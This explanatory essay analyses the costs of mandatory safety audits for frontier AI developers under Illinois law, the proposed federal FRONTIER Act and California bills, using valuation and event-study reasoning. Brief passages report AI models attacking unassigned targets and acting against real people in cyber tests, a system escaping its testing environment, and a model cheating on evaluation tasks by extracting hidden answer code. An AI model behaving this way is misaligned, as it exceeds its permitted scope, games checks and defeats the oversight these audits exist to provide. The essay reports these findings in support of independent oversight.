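# Mandatory safety audits of frontier AI developers: what they would cost and how investors price the risk

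## What an audit can cost and how costs affect a company's value

In a safety audit of an artificial intelligence company, outsiders examine how the company finds and controls the dangers of its models. The audits discussed here apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, and cover catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone build a weapon or that escapes its developer's control. In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require such audits every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The requirement begins in 2028 and applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, 2026).

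Investors now put a daily price on a company whose main business is frontier AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed its shares in November 2026. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, circulated an essay in favour of significant federal regulation, including outside testing and audits. *Anthropic stock soars Monday as CEO pushes for federal regulations* (Nitzberg, 2026) reported that the shares jumped the same day, and *Anthropic Shares Rise 11.4% Alongside CEO’s Federal AI Proposal* (EconoTimes, 2026) gave the rise as 11.4 percent. A single day's rise cannot establish that investors welcome audits, or even that they do not fear them, though either may be true. The reasons depend on what audits cost, how large that cost is relative to the company's value, and how share prices respond to news.

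### Evaluations, compliance audits and adequacy assessments

People use the word "audit" for work of very different depth. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as both verification and evaluation, carried out by auditors with deep access to non-public information. Verification checks whether a specific claim is true, such as a developer's statement of how much computing power a training run used. Evaluation measures or analyses the properties of a model or of the organisation that runs it.

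In the industry, "evaluation" usually has the narrower meaning of a test of what a model can do or tends to do. For example, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes simulated cybersecurity exercises that the AI Security Institute, a British government body, ran on an OpenAI model before its release. The model attacked targets outside its assignment more often than earlier OpenAI models had. This finding about the model doesn't show whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

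A compliance audit checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework, the written rules that most large developers have published for finding, measuring and reducing catastrophic risks. The act that the Illinois General Assembly passed requires this kind of audit. A company with a lax framework can pass such an audit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that Anthropic limits its own voluntary outside reviews to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem with vague rules. If almost any behaviour satisfies a commitment, checking compliance with it is a formality.

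In an adequacy assessment, the auditor judges whether the safety measures are good enough, whatever the framework requires. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, came close to this when it reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report. Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR agreed, partly because of its own tests, but judged that Anthropic's evidence was not enough to establish that conclusion. The evidence included a staff survey with too small a sample, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no" when summarising the results. A compliance auditor could have confirmed that Anthropic wrote the report on time without discovering that its evidence was inadequate.

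The cost of an audit depends on how thorough it is. In the cheapest version that Homewood and colleagues describe, an accounting firm reads policies and organisation charts and applies the framework as it stands. In the most thorough version, accountants and technical specialists also examine internal reports, monitoring systems and code, and check the framework control by control. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, each costing more than the last because the auditors take less on trust. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible.

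### Three costs and three possible savings

The direct cost of an audit is the auditors' fee plus the staff time and computing power the developer uses for it. According to Homewood and colleagues, senior managers negotiate terms, employees sit for interviews, and lawyers oversee which documents the reviewers see. Fees usually depend on the hours worked, so a company whose records are scattered across many teams pays more. Some older estimates give a sense of scale, though they concern the European Union's AI Act and not safety audits of frontier developers. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites figures of up to €400,000 for some types of AI system, and of up to 17 percent of a system's total cost. For a company that takes in €500 million a year, €400,000 is 0.08 percent of revenue.

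Delay cost is the profit a developer loses by training, using or selling a model later. Its size depends on what happens after a bad finding. Homewood and colleagues consider three policies: carry on regardless, hold certain actions until the developer complies in key areas, or hold them until it complies everywhere. The assessor can also cause delays. In August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported that AI agents in one of its own cyber tests had acted against real people. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and could resume most of its evaluation work only around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). If the law had required those tests before release, developers with finished models would have had to wait.

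Remediation cost is the cost of fixing what the auditors find. It can be trivial, as with the larger survey sample that METR recommended, or it can mean keeping a finished model off the market. A developer that would have found the same fault a month later, or after an accident, would have paid for the repair anyway, so the audit's cost is only the difference between fixing it now and fixing it then. Likewise, delay counts as a cost of the audit only if the company would not have spent that time on its own safety tests.

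Brundage and colleagues argue that audits also save money. Auditors may catch faults before they cause accidents and lawsuits. An outside opinion may persuade customers, especially governments, that hesitate to take a developer's word. Audits may also lower the cost of capital, the yearly return that investors require for holding a company's shares or debt, in part because insurers need reliable data on risk before they offer cover. These arguments are not yet backed by measurements, and audits could instead raise some costs. Homewood and colleagues point out that if a review shows a company knew of a danger and failed to respond, it can help prove negligence in court. They also worry about leaks, and cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020.

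A legal mandate also changes the savings. When every large developer must have an audit report, only the report's contents can impress a customer. Some of an audit's benefit also goes to competitors. Brundage and colleagues recall that the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant set back a whole industry. A developer that prevents a similar accident protects its rivals' business as well as its own, so it has less reason to pay for that protection voluntarily.

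The burden of an audit depends on the size of the company. Negotiating the contract, settling confidentiality terms and explaining the framework to newcomers take about as much work at a small developer as at a large one, so Homewood and colleagues think reviews may be too expensive for smaller companies. A fixed cost of $5 million is 1 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million and 0.01 percent for one that takes in $50 billion. Testing hours, by contrast, grow with the number of models and the ways the developer uses them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for example, covered the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, which adds work even when a model has no customers. Delay costs grow with the profit the late model would have earned.

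A law that imposes mostly fixed costs thus favours large developers, and might raise their share prices by discouraging new competitors. Revenue thresholds like the one in Illinois reduce this advantage by exempting small companies. If a law regularly delays releases, the biggest sellers lose the most in dollars.

### From a yearly cost to a loss of value

A company's shares are worth the future profits that investors expect, with distant profits counting for less. If investors require a yearly return r, a dollar due in one year is worth 1/(1 + r) today, a dollar due in two years 1/(1 + r)², and so on. The endless series adds up to 1/r. An audit bill of C dollars a year also reduces taxable profit, so at a tax rate t the shareholders bear only C(1 − t). If the bill recurs forever,

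loss of value ≈ C(1 − t)/r.

A company with no taxable profit bears the whole of C until it can set its losses against later profits.

The cost of a one-off delay depends on whether the developer still earns the profit later or loses it. Suppose a model would earn a profit M over its life and the developer releases it d years late. If customers wait, the developer collects M later and loses about r × d × M, the return it would have earned on the money in the meantime. If a rival's next model makes this one obsolete on the same date regardless of the delay, the developer loses the profit from the missing months. The second case is more plausible in a fast race.

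Suppose a rare disaster has a yearly probability p and would destroy a share L of the company's value. The expected loss each year is then pL of that value. If the company earns a steady after-tax profit F and investors require a return r, it would be worth F/r without this risk and is worth about F/(r + pL) with it. The risk lowers the company's value as much as adding pL to r would, but it doesn't always change r itself. Investors who own many companies can spread the risk of an accident that hurts only one of them, so that risk lowers expected profit and leaves r roughly unchanged. The risk of an accident that would lower the value of the whole market also raises r, because investors can't diversify it away.

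A hypothetical developer makes an after-tax profit of $20 billion a year, pays tax at 25 percent and is not growing. At a cost of capital of 10 percent, it is worth $200 billion. Each year it releases one model, which earns $4 billion after tax before the next model replaces it.

| Change | Loss of value | Share of $200 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Audit bill of $100 million a year, forever | $0.75 billion | 0.4% |
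| One release three months late, customers wait | $0.1 billion | 0.05% |
| One release three months late, sales go to rivals | $1 billion | 0.5% |
| Every yearly release three months late, sales go to rivals | $10 billion | 5% |
| Cost of capital rises from 10% to 10.25% | $4.9 billion | 2.4% |
| New 1% yearly chance of losing 30% of value | $5.8 billion | 2.9% |

An audit bill of $100 million a year would cost shareholders less than a sixth of what they would lose from a quarter-point rise in the cost of capital. If the developer already faced the 1 percent yearly chance of disaster, the audits would pay for themselves by lowering it to about 0.87 percent. If they instead raised the chance by the same amount, say through a leak of trade secrets, their total cost would be about twice the bill. No one can estimate a yearly probability of disaster to within a tenth of a percentage point, so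 this calculation cannot settle whether audits are worth having, but it does show that the fee usually matters less than the audits' effect on risk.

The contrast is greater when profit grows. If profit grows at a yearly rate g, the company is worth F/(r − g). A developer with a profit of $10 billion that grows by 5 percent a year is also worth $200 billion at a 10 percent cost of capital, but the same quarter-point rise lowers its value by $9.5 billion, or 4.8 percent. Investors in AI companies pay mostly for profits far in the future, so changes in r, g or p matter a great deal to them.

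### Measuring how a share price reacts

An event study estimates how much a piece of news changed a company's value. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, sets out the procedure. The researcher fixes the day of the news and a short window around it, then takes an earlier period, often 120 or 250 trading days, and works out how the share normally moves with the market. That gives two numbers: a, the share's average return on a day when the market stands still, and b, the strength with which it follows the market. Then

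abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return).

Suppose a is zero, b is 1.5, and on the day of the news the market rises by 1 percent and the share by 4 percent. The abnormal return is 2.5 percent. The researcher compares this with the standard deviation of the share's abnormal returns on ordinary days. If that is 3 percent, a move of 2.5 percent is not unusual. By convention, the move would have to exceed about two standard deviations, here 6 percent, to be attributed to the news. The invented developer's audit bill, at 0.4 percent of its value, would be too small to detect this way even if every investor priced it correctly and immediately.

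Researchers usually deal with this by averaging over many companies, since random movements partly cancel. MacKinlay calculates that with fifty companies and a true effect of 1 percent, a test detects the effect 94 percent of the time using daily returns, 35 percent using weekly returns and 12 percent using monthly returns. In the studies MacKinlay surveys, shares of takeover targets rose more than 20 percent on average, while shares of companies that announced a new share issue fell about 3 percent and shares of those that announced new debt fell 0.23 percent. The effect of an ordinary audit fee would be about as small as that of new debt, and there are fewer than fifty listed frontier developers to average over.

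A newly listed company has no earlier period from which to estimate a and b, so researchers set a to zero and b to one, which means subtracting the market's return from the share's. MacKinlay advises doing this only when necessary, because it can bias the result, but it was necessary for Anthropic on 30 November. The 11.4 percent is an actual return, and a few days of trading are little evidence of how much the share moves on an ordinary day.

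Prices also respond only to the part of the news that investors did not expect. MacKinlay's worked example, which covers 600 earnings announcements by thirty large American companies, therefore sorts the announcements by how far earnings departed from analysts' forecasts, not by whether they rose or fell. Similarly, if a law would reduce a company's value by D and investors think it has a probability q of passing, the price has already fallen by qD before the vote, and passage lowers it only by the remaining (1 − q)D. If D is 5 percent and q is 80 percent, passage lowers the price by 1 percent of the company's original value, and someone who looked only at that day's price change would underestimate the cost by a factor of five.

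This makes legislation hard to study. *Event study methods in corporate governance studies* (Ekkayokkaya et al., 2023) defines the event date as the day on which the market first learns the news, and a bill that legislators debate for a year has no such day. MacKinlay reports that Schipper and Thompson, who studied rules on mergers, tried to solve this problem by using dates on which the chance of passage changed. Their results were largely insignificant, and it was unclear whether the rules had no effect or the dates were too imprecise to show one. EventStudyTools' *Stock Market Responses to Economy-Wide Events* describes another problem with studying sweeping rules. If the news moves the whole market, subtracting the market's return also subtracts part of the effect.

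So a company can disclose a risk without any visible change in its share price. Investors may have already known of the risk, judged pL to be small, or paid no attention, and an unchanged price is consistent with all three. The effect of disclosure is even harder to measure for a new listing, because the prospectus, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public, sets out the risks before the first trade, so there is no earlier price for comparison. The share price also excludes some of the potential harm, because shareholders can lose no more than they invested. L therefore cannot exceed 1, and harm to outsiders beyond what the company could pay in damages does not reduce the value of its shares any further.

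## The Illinois audit law and the federal FRONTIER Act

Most of the Illinois law follows earlier statutes in California and New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), but Illinois added the audit. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the law in early July 2026, he argued that Congress should have passed similar legislation and that Illinois was acting because it had not, the Daily Herald reported. Later that month, two members of Congress proposed a federal law that would replace the Illinois audit with a very similar one and add a much deeper inspection for the largest companies.

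### What the Illinois auditor checks

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of any company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliated companies' revenue counts toward that total. A small AI laboratory that trained such a model would therefore need an audit if it belonged to a large bank, but an independent laboratory that had raised billions from investors and sold little would not.

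From 1 January 2028 each of these companies must publish a safety framework that describes how it approaches ten topics. The topics include the capabilities it considers dangerous, how it decides whether to release a model, how it guards models against theft, and the risks of models that only its own staff use. The framework deals with catastrophic risks, meaning the risk that a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage.

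The company must hire an auditor every year. The auditor needs experience with specialists in the safety of frontier models, neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The audit covers the whole section of the act that contains the framework requirement. Besides comparing the company's conduct with its framework, the auditor therefore checks whether the company published a report on each new model by the day of its release, whether it sent the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and whether it made materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

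Checking the company's statements could take the most work. An auditor can confirm in minutes that a report was published on time, but to judge whether "the risk is very low" is misleading, the auditor has to examine the evidence behind it, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report. The act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so an auditor could probably stop after establishing that the company had grounds for what it wrote. Auditors could still interpret this clause very differently, so their fees could vary widely.

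The act gives the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit but does not mention interviews with staff or direct use of the models. The company may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may forbid copying, which lowers the risk of leaks but adds to the auditor's hours. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

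The direct cost also includes a state charge. Starting in 2027, large developers must register and pay their share of what the state emergency management agency expects to spend on administering the act. If the agency expected to spend $5 million a year and five developers split it equally, each would pay $1 million. The act does not cap the charge and contains no estimate of it or of auditors' fees.

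The act does not require a clean audit before a developer releases a model. The penalties are also small for companies of this size. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The hypothetical developer from the previous section earns $20 billion a year and is worth $200 billion. A $3 million fine every year forever would lower its value by about $30 million, or 0.015 percent. If the audit cost more than $3 million, a company that cared only about the fine would skip the audit. A real company would also have to consider how customers, insurers and other regulators would react to open defiance. One skipped audit might also lead to several violations, since the company would have no report to publish either.

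### The incentive to promise less

The act specifies the topics a framework must cover and leaves most of the content to the developer. This limits the cost of the audit, because the developer decides how many promises the auditor has to check. It also makes precise promises more expensive than vague ones.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework that an outside laboratory will test every new model for 200 hours before release. The developer pays for the tests and for the auditor's time to check the records. If one model gets only 150 hours, the developer also faces a published finding and possibly a fine, because failing to follow its own framework is a violation. If the developer had promised testing "appropriate to the risk", it could have run the same tests and no auditor would have found a deviation.

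The same freedom limits the cost of remediation. A developer that has broken its own rule can change its conduct or change the rule, and the act allows it to change the rule as long as it publishes the new version within 30 days and justifies it. Unless the company has other reasons to keep the rule, it need spend no more on fixing a bad finding than it takes to rewrite a paragraph and defend it publicly.

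The main restraint on a developer weakening its safety framework is public embarrassment, because journalists, customers and rivals can compare the old version with the new one. The risk of lawsuits, however, gives developers a reason to promise less. The act gives injured people no right to sue under it, but it leaves their other legal remedies intact, so a published deviation from the framework might serve as evidence in an ordinary negligence case. No one has yet been through an Illinois audit, so there is no record of which pressure is stronger. The fines are too small to determine what a large developer does.

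### The FRONTIER Act's compliance audit

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. They had developed it as part of a wider plan for federal AI law, the Great American AI Act, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office. Co-sponsor Scott Franklin argued that tying the rules to spending on AI would spare smaller innovators. Another co-sponsor, Erin Houchin, pointed to an advanced AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week.

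The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers by their revenue and spending over the previous 36 months. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" developer, those thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion. Both must also have trained a model above the same computing threshold as in Illinois. An independent laboratory with billions from investors but little revenue is not subject to the Illinois audit, but it could be a large developer under the federal bill.

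For such a company, revenue is a poor measure of the burden. At the bottom of the range, it takes in about $17 million a year but spends at least $333 million on AI. A $1 million audit would be 6 percent of that revenue and at most 0.3 percent of the AI spending. Investors already fund far larger expenses, so Franklin's claim holds up reasonably well for the fee. It applies less clearly to the time of senior safety staff, who may be few at a company of this size.

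The FRONTIER Act would require every large developer to have a yearly compliance audit, beginning within a year of enactment. Much of its wording matches the Illinois act, including the bans on financial ties and on fees that depend on the result, but there are two important differences. The auditor would get access to personnel and systems as well as materials, which should make the audit more informative and more expensive. The Commerce Department would also set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and review them every year. A company could still save money by promising nothing beyond the minimum, but it could no longer rewrite its framework to require less.

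The bill would also charge large developers a registration fee to cover only the cost of running the register, whereas Illinois bills developers for administering its entire act. A large developer that hadn't registered and paid could not lawfully develop, deploy or operate a frontier model, and would owe $10,000 for each day it did so.

### Adequacy assessments for the largest companies

Very large developers would need a continuing adequacy assessment in addition to the compliance audit. An independent verification organization, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department for this work, would judge whether the developer's framework, management and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The assessment would also cover models that the company uses only internally. The organization would choose how often to report, with a minimum of once every six months. It would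 send each report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not negotiate the wording before officials see it.

The direct cost would be much higher than that of a compliance audit, since the assessor has to keep up with the company's models all year. Some work would also be duplicated, because the summary the company sends to the government after each assessment must include the assessor's view of whether the company follows its framework, which the compliance auditor has already judged. The bill doesn't specify whether one organization may do both jobs.

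How much the company has to fix depends on what "acceptable" means. The bill in the U.S. House of Representatives defines it as mitigation good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of each. In symbols, a model with benefits B that has a probability p of causing harm H is acceptable if

B > p × H.

Suppose a model brings society $10 billion of benefits and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The model passes if the probability of catastrophe is below 1 percent. That standard is very permissive, and becomes more so as models become more useful. It also compares total benefits with total expected harm, whereas an economist would usually compare the costs and benefits of the next safeguard. A $10 million safeguard that cut the probability from 0.9 to 0.5 percent would avoid $4 billion in expected harm, but the model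 would pass without it.

Assessors have a reason to be stricter than the formula. The department must revoke an assessor's licence if models it verified turn out to be insufficiently safe, unless the assessor had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. An assessor can therefore protect its licence by recording every weakness it finds, which probably lengthens the list of recommended fixes. The bill also makes licensed assessors immune from claims over catastrophes, except where wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury. This immunity should lower fees, since assessors would need less insurance. Neither rule removes the conflict of interest created by letting developers choose and pay their assessors.

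Assessments would become compulsory under such a law one year after the department licenses the first organization with the capacity to do them, so developers would not be in breach merely because no qualified assessor existed. If a president signed the law on 1 July 2027 and the department took the full 180 days allowed to write the licensing rules, assessments could not become compulsory until the end of 2028.

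### Corrections, suspensions and fines

The company has 14 days after receiving an assessment report to tell the assessor what it has done or will do about each recommendation. The assessor then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough. The company must send the opinion to the government within 30 days of receiving the report. If new information later overturns a finding, the assessor must send a supplementary report within a week, and the whole exchange must be finished in 21 days. The department can also order an extra assessment at any time, such as after a safety incident or a major change to a model.

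The bill sets these deadlines for responding but none for making the repairs. Its section on assessments does not directly require a company to carry out a recommendation, and leaves the question of when corrective action is mandatory to later regulations. The largest remediation costs in the bill therefore depend on regulations that have not yet been written, and investors cannot estimate them from the bill alone.

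A very large developer that fails to hire an assessor, withholds access or misses a reporting deadline could owe up to $1 million for each day the violation continues. A year of maximum fines would total $365 million, which is more than a hundred times the highest Illinois fine for a single repeat violation and 1.8 percent of the hypothetical developer's profit. The same daily maximum applies to a large developer that skips its compliance audit. Courts could also order the company to comply.

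The bill's strongest power is the emergency order. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An assessor who finds such a risk must report it to the secretary within 72 hours, so an assessment can lead to a suspension within days. The process then runs as follows:

1. The secretary issues a provisional order, normally after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. In an urgent case the order can come first.
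2. The company has ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most.
3. Before it lapses, the secretary may replace it with a final order, which lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new written finding each time.

A company could not challenge the provisional order in court until a final order followed, except on constitutional grounds. The hypothetical developer releases a model each year that earns $4 billion after tax, so 45 days off the market would cost it $0.5 billion if the sales went to rivals. A further 90 days would bring the loss to about $1.5 billion, or 0.7 percent of the company's value. The order would also apply to modified versions of the model and, unless it exempted them, to later models trained largely on the model's outputs, so the next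 release could be late too.

Audits add to this cost only by making a suspension more likely. If assessments raised the yearly chance of a 45-day suspension by two percentage points, the expected loss would be about $10 million a year. But an assessor who catches a fault early could lower that chance. Violating an order carries a penalty of up to $10 million a day, slightly less than the $11 million a day the suspended model would otherwise earn. A wilful violation can also lead to up to ten years in prison.

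One clause would make emergency orders the only way for the federal government, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This might reassure investors, because any such restriction would have to follow a defined procedure with deadlines rather than one improvised by an administration.

The table shows where the different costs arise. Its last row refers to a California bill discussed below.

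| Provision | Direct cost | Delay cost | Remediation cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois compliance audit | Auditor's fee, staff time, share of state expenses | None required | Follow the framework or rewrite it |
| FRONTIER Act compliance audit | Auditor's fee, staff time, registration fee | None required | Follow the framework or rewrite it, down to the federal minimum |
| FRONTIER Act adequacy assessment | Assessor's fee, at least two reports a year, fast replies | Possible while the company makes corrections | Depends on recommendations and future regulations |
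| FRONTIER Act emergency order | Lawyers and hearings | Up to 45 days, then 90 days at a time | Whatever ends the imminent danger |
| Assure Act | Staff time for evaluators inside the company | Risk assessment before internal use and before release | Emergency orders to contain an incident |

### Audit clauses in California and New York

California's legislators have considered mandatory audits since 2024. *SB 1047* would have created a Board of Frontier Models, and the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed amendments that would have required third-party audits from 2028. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. A successor, SB 53, initially required independent audits from 2030, but its sponsors removed that requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to the committee. The version that became law in 2025 requires published frameworks and incident reports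 but no audits.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, does not require an audit either. Latham & Watkins says the Illinois audit has "no analog in California or New York law", and Davis Wright Tremaine's comparison of the Illinois and New York laws lists the audit among the features that Illinois added. A developer that obeys all three state laws therefore has to buy one compliance audit a year.

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two bills to regulate AI auditors, although California had not yet required anyone to hire them. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organizations. AB 1405 requires a state agency to create a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars unregistered people from conducting covered audits from that date, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Both laws define a covered audit as an assessment of the controls,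 processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Senator Jerry McNerney's reason for writing SB 813 was much like Pritzker's: Washington was "unable or unwilling" to act, according to his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

Illinois, by contrast, required auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" before people in the field had agreed on what those were. In the month he signed the two laws, Newsom asked a group of experts whether to set standards for an adequate AI audit (Johnson, 2026, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*). More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter that month calling for standards for independent evaluators. If no standard exists by 2028, the first Illinois audits could be cheap because an auditor can choose an easy method, or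 expensive because a cautious auditor checks everything.

Newsom also asked the group whether to require embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work continuously inside a developer. A bill to require them came on 7 December 2026. According to *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office, the state would assign evaluators to every developer that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. That threshold is less than a third of the yearly spending that makes a developer "large" under the FRONTIER Act. Companies would have to report critical incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were in imminent danger. The state's Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders.

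The bill also requires developers to assess each frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally and before releasing it. This could delay models even when nothing is wrong with them. If the assessments delayed each of the hypothetical developer's yearly releases by a month, and sales in that month went to rivals, the company would lose $333 million a year, or 1.7 percent of its value. The real figure would probably be lower, because the main American rivals would face the same rule and many developers already run such tests.

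*RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary that endorses the bill, lists two OpenAI employees in favour and a Google DeepMind researcher who hoped that Google would support it. They were giving their own opinions, and their employers may disagree. The commentary also covers a companion proposal, SB 27, which would limit how much computing power developers may devote to AI research. This cap could cost a developer far more than any auditor's fee, so investors who hear that California wants "AI safety rules" will have to distinguish between the two bills.

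### Whether several laws would mean several audits

Opponents of state audit rules worry most about duplication. Xinhua reported that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's SB 813 and AB 1405 because they would create a separate state regime while national and international standards were still developing. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act similarly argue for a single national standard instead of differing state rules.

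Only Illinois requires an audit so far, so a patchwork of state audit requirements is still a prediction. The cost of a patchwork would depend on how much work the audits could share. If an audit for one state cost $1 million, $800,000 of that might pay for work that any state would accept, such as learning how the company is organised and reading its test records. Five separate audits would then cost $5 million, while one audit with five sets of state-specific checks would cost $1.8 million. The state laws share a template, which makes sharing work easier, and the Illinois act does not prevent an auditor from writing a report that also satisfies another state.

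Illinois lets a developer comply by following a federal law instead, if the state judges that law equivalent and the law requires audits at least as strict as Illinois's. Illinois has no such provision for other states' laws. California's register could reduce the choice of auditors, because a firm that works only in Illinois would have to register before its work could count as a covered audit in California.

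The Assure Act would have its own state choose the evaluators, so a developer could not substitute the auditor it hired for Illinois. The evaluators' notes might shorten the Illinois audit, but only if both states let the auditor see and rely on them. Powers to suspend models are even harder to combine, because if two governments can each stop a model, the developer has to satisfy the stricter one.

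The FRONTIER Act would remove much of this overlap by overriding state requirements on risk disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting. That would end the Illinois audit and, if California passes the Assure Act, California's embedded evaluators. The clause does not mention a state's power to suspend a model or to require a developer to run its own tests before release. Courts might read it more broadly, but as written it would let states keep these rules, which are the most likely to delay a product. The draft Great American AI Act goes further and would, for three years, override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). No one had formally introduced that draft by early December.

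For the largest developers, the FRONTIER Act would not be cheaper than the rules in force now. It would replace one state audit with a nearly identical federal one and add the adequacy assessment. They would save money only if many states were otherwise going to pass demanding laws. A large developer below the $5 billion threshold would benefit more, because it would gain protection from new state audits without having to undergo the assessment.

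This helps to explain why some developers support regulation. In September, OpenAI backed both California laws and urged Congress to adopt mandatory national requirements based on what models can do. Its support for the state laws is weak evidence that it considers audits cheap, because neither law requires it to hire an auditor. Its call for federal rules is stronger evidence, though a company may want a national standard mainly to avoid fifty state ones. Amodei said in November that Anthropic also favours federal audits. A wish to burden smaller competitors is a less convincing explanation, because the FRONTIER Act's heaviest requirements apply only to the largest developers.

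*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, gives a different argument for outside checks. AI changes so fast that governments risk locking in bad rules if they act early and allowing serious harm if they wait. SB 53 responds by letting companies design their own safeguards, requiring them to disclose the evidence and having public bodies verify it. The report concludes that California needs a stronger supply of evaluators and assessors. One of its writers has since moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI, though a call for more scrutiny does not obviously favour either company. If the report is right about the shortage, a law that suddenly required audits everywhere would raise their price, and California's slower approach might save developers money.

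The FRONTIER Act will lapse if it has not passed by the time the next Congress begins on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. Until a federal law passes, developers can plan with confidence only for the Illinois audit, the cheapest of the inspections described here.

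## What outside testing of AI models costs today

No developer has yet bought an Illinois audit, so the best guide to its price is the testing that outsiders already do on new models. Developers pay no fee for some of this work. Donors and taxpayers fund many of the assessors, and developers provide access, computing power and staff time.

### What assessors do before a release

The nonprofit METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI gave METR access to the finished model, a version without guardrails, and the model's unedited reasoning (METR, 2026). It also supplied a setup guide and updated its answers to a METR questionnaire about its safety practices.

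METR gave the model software tasks of different lengths, measured by the time a skilled person needs for them, to estimate the length at which the model fails half the time. But the model cheated often, for instance by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure. Counting it as success raised the estimate to over 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tests. METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, but it relied partly on the general trend in AI capabilities and on scores that OpenAI had shared.

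Assessors therefore have to keep replacing their tests, which costs money even when no audit is under way. Most of the tasks behind METR's original measurements took people eight hours or less, and METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes work on longer ones. If METR added 100 tasks that each took a contractor 40 hours at $100 an hour, it would spend $400,000 just to time one person on each task.

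The arrangement with OpenAI also fell short of an audit. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR did not change its conclusions after OpenAI's review, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Assessors usually have little time to test a model before its release. The blogger miclchen collected the published figures on testing time in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, with the help of an AI model, and checked some of them by hand. Many developers disclose no dates, so the releases with published figures may not be typical.

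| Release | Assessor | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days |

Giving outside testers less time with a model lowers the cost, but the developer may get nothing useful from the test. Apollo Research, a London company that tests whether models secretly pursue aims of their own, received a version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before the release. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because the necessary experiments would have taken too long to develop.

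Developers can voluntarily sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those who sign commit to having independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models. The code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. METR received GPT-5 exactly 20 business days before the model's release but spent only three weeks testing it.

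The code lets a developer go without outside evaluators if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process, or if it has made reasonable efforts to find a qualified evaluator and failed. The second exception limits how much a shortage of evaluators can raise costs, because a developer may be able to release the model without the outside test instead of bidding up the price. The FRONTIER Act has a similar exception for its adequacy assessments.

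### Budgets and who pays

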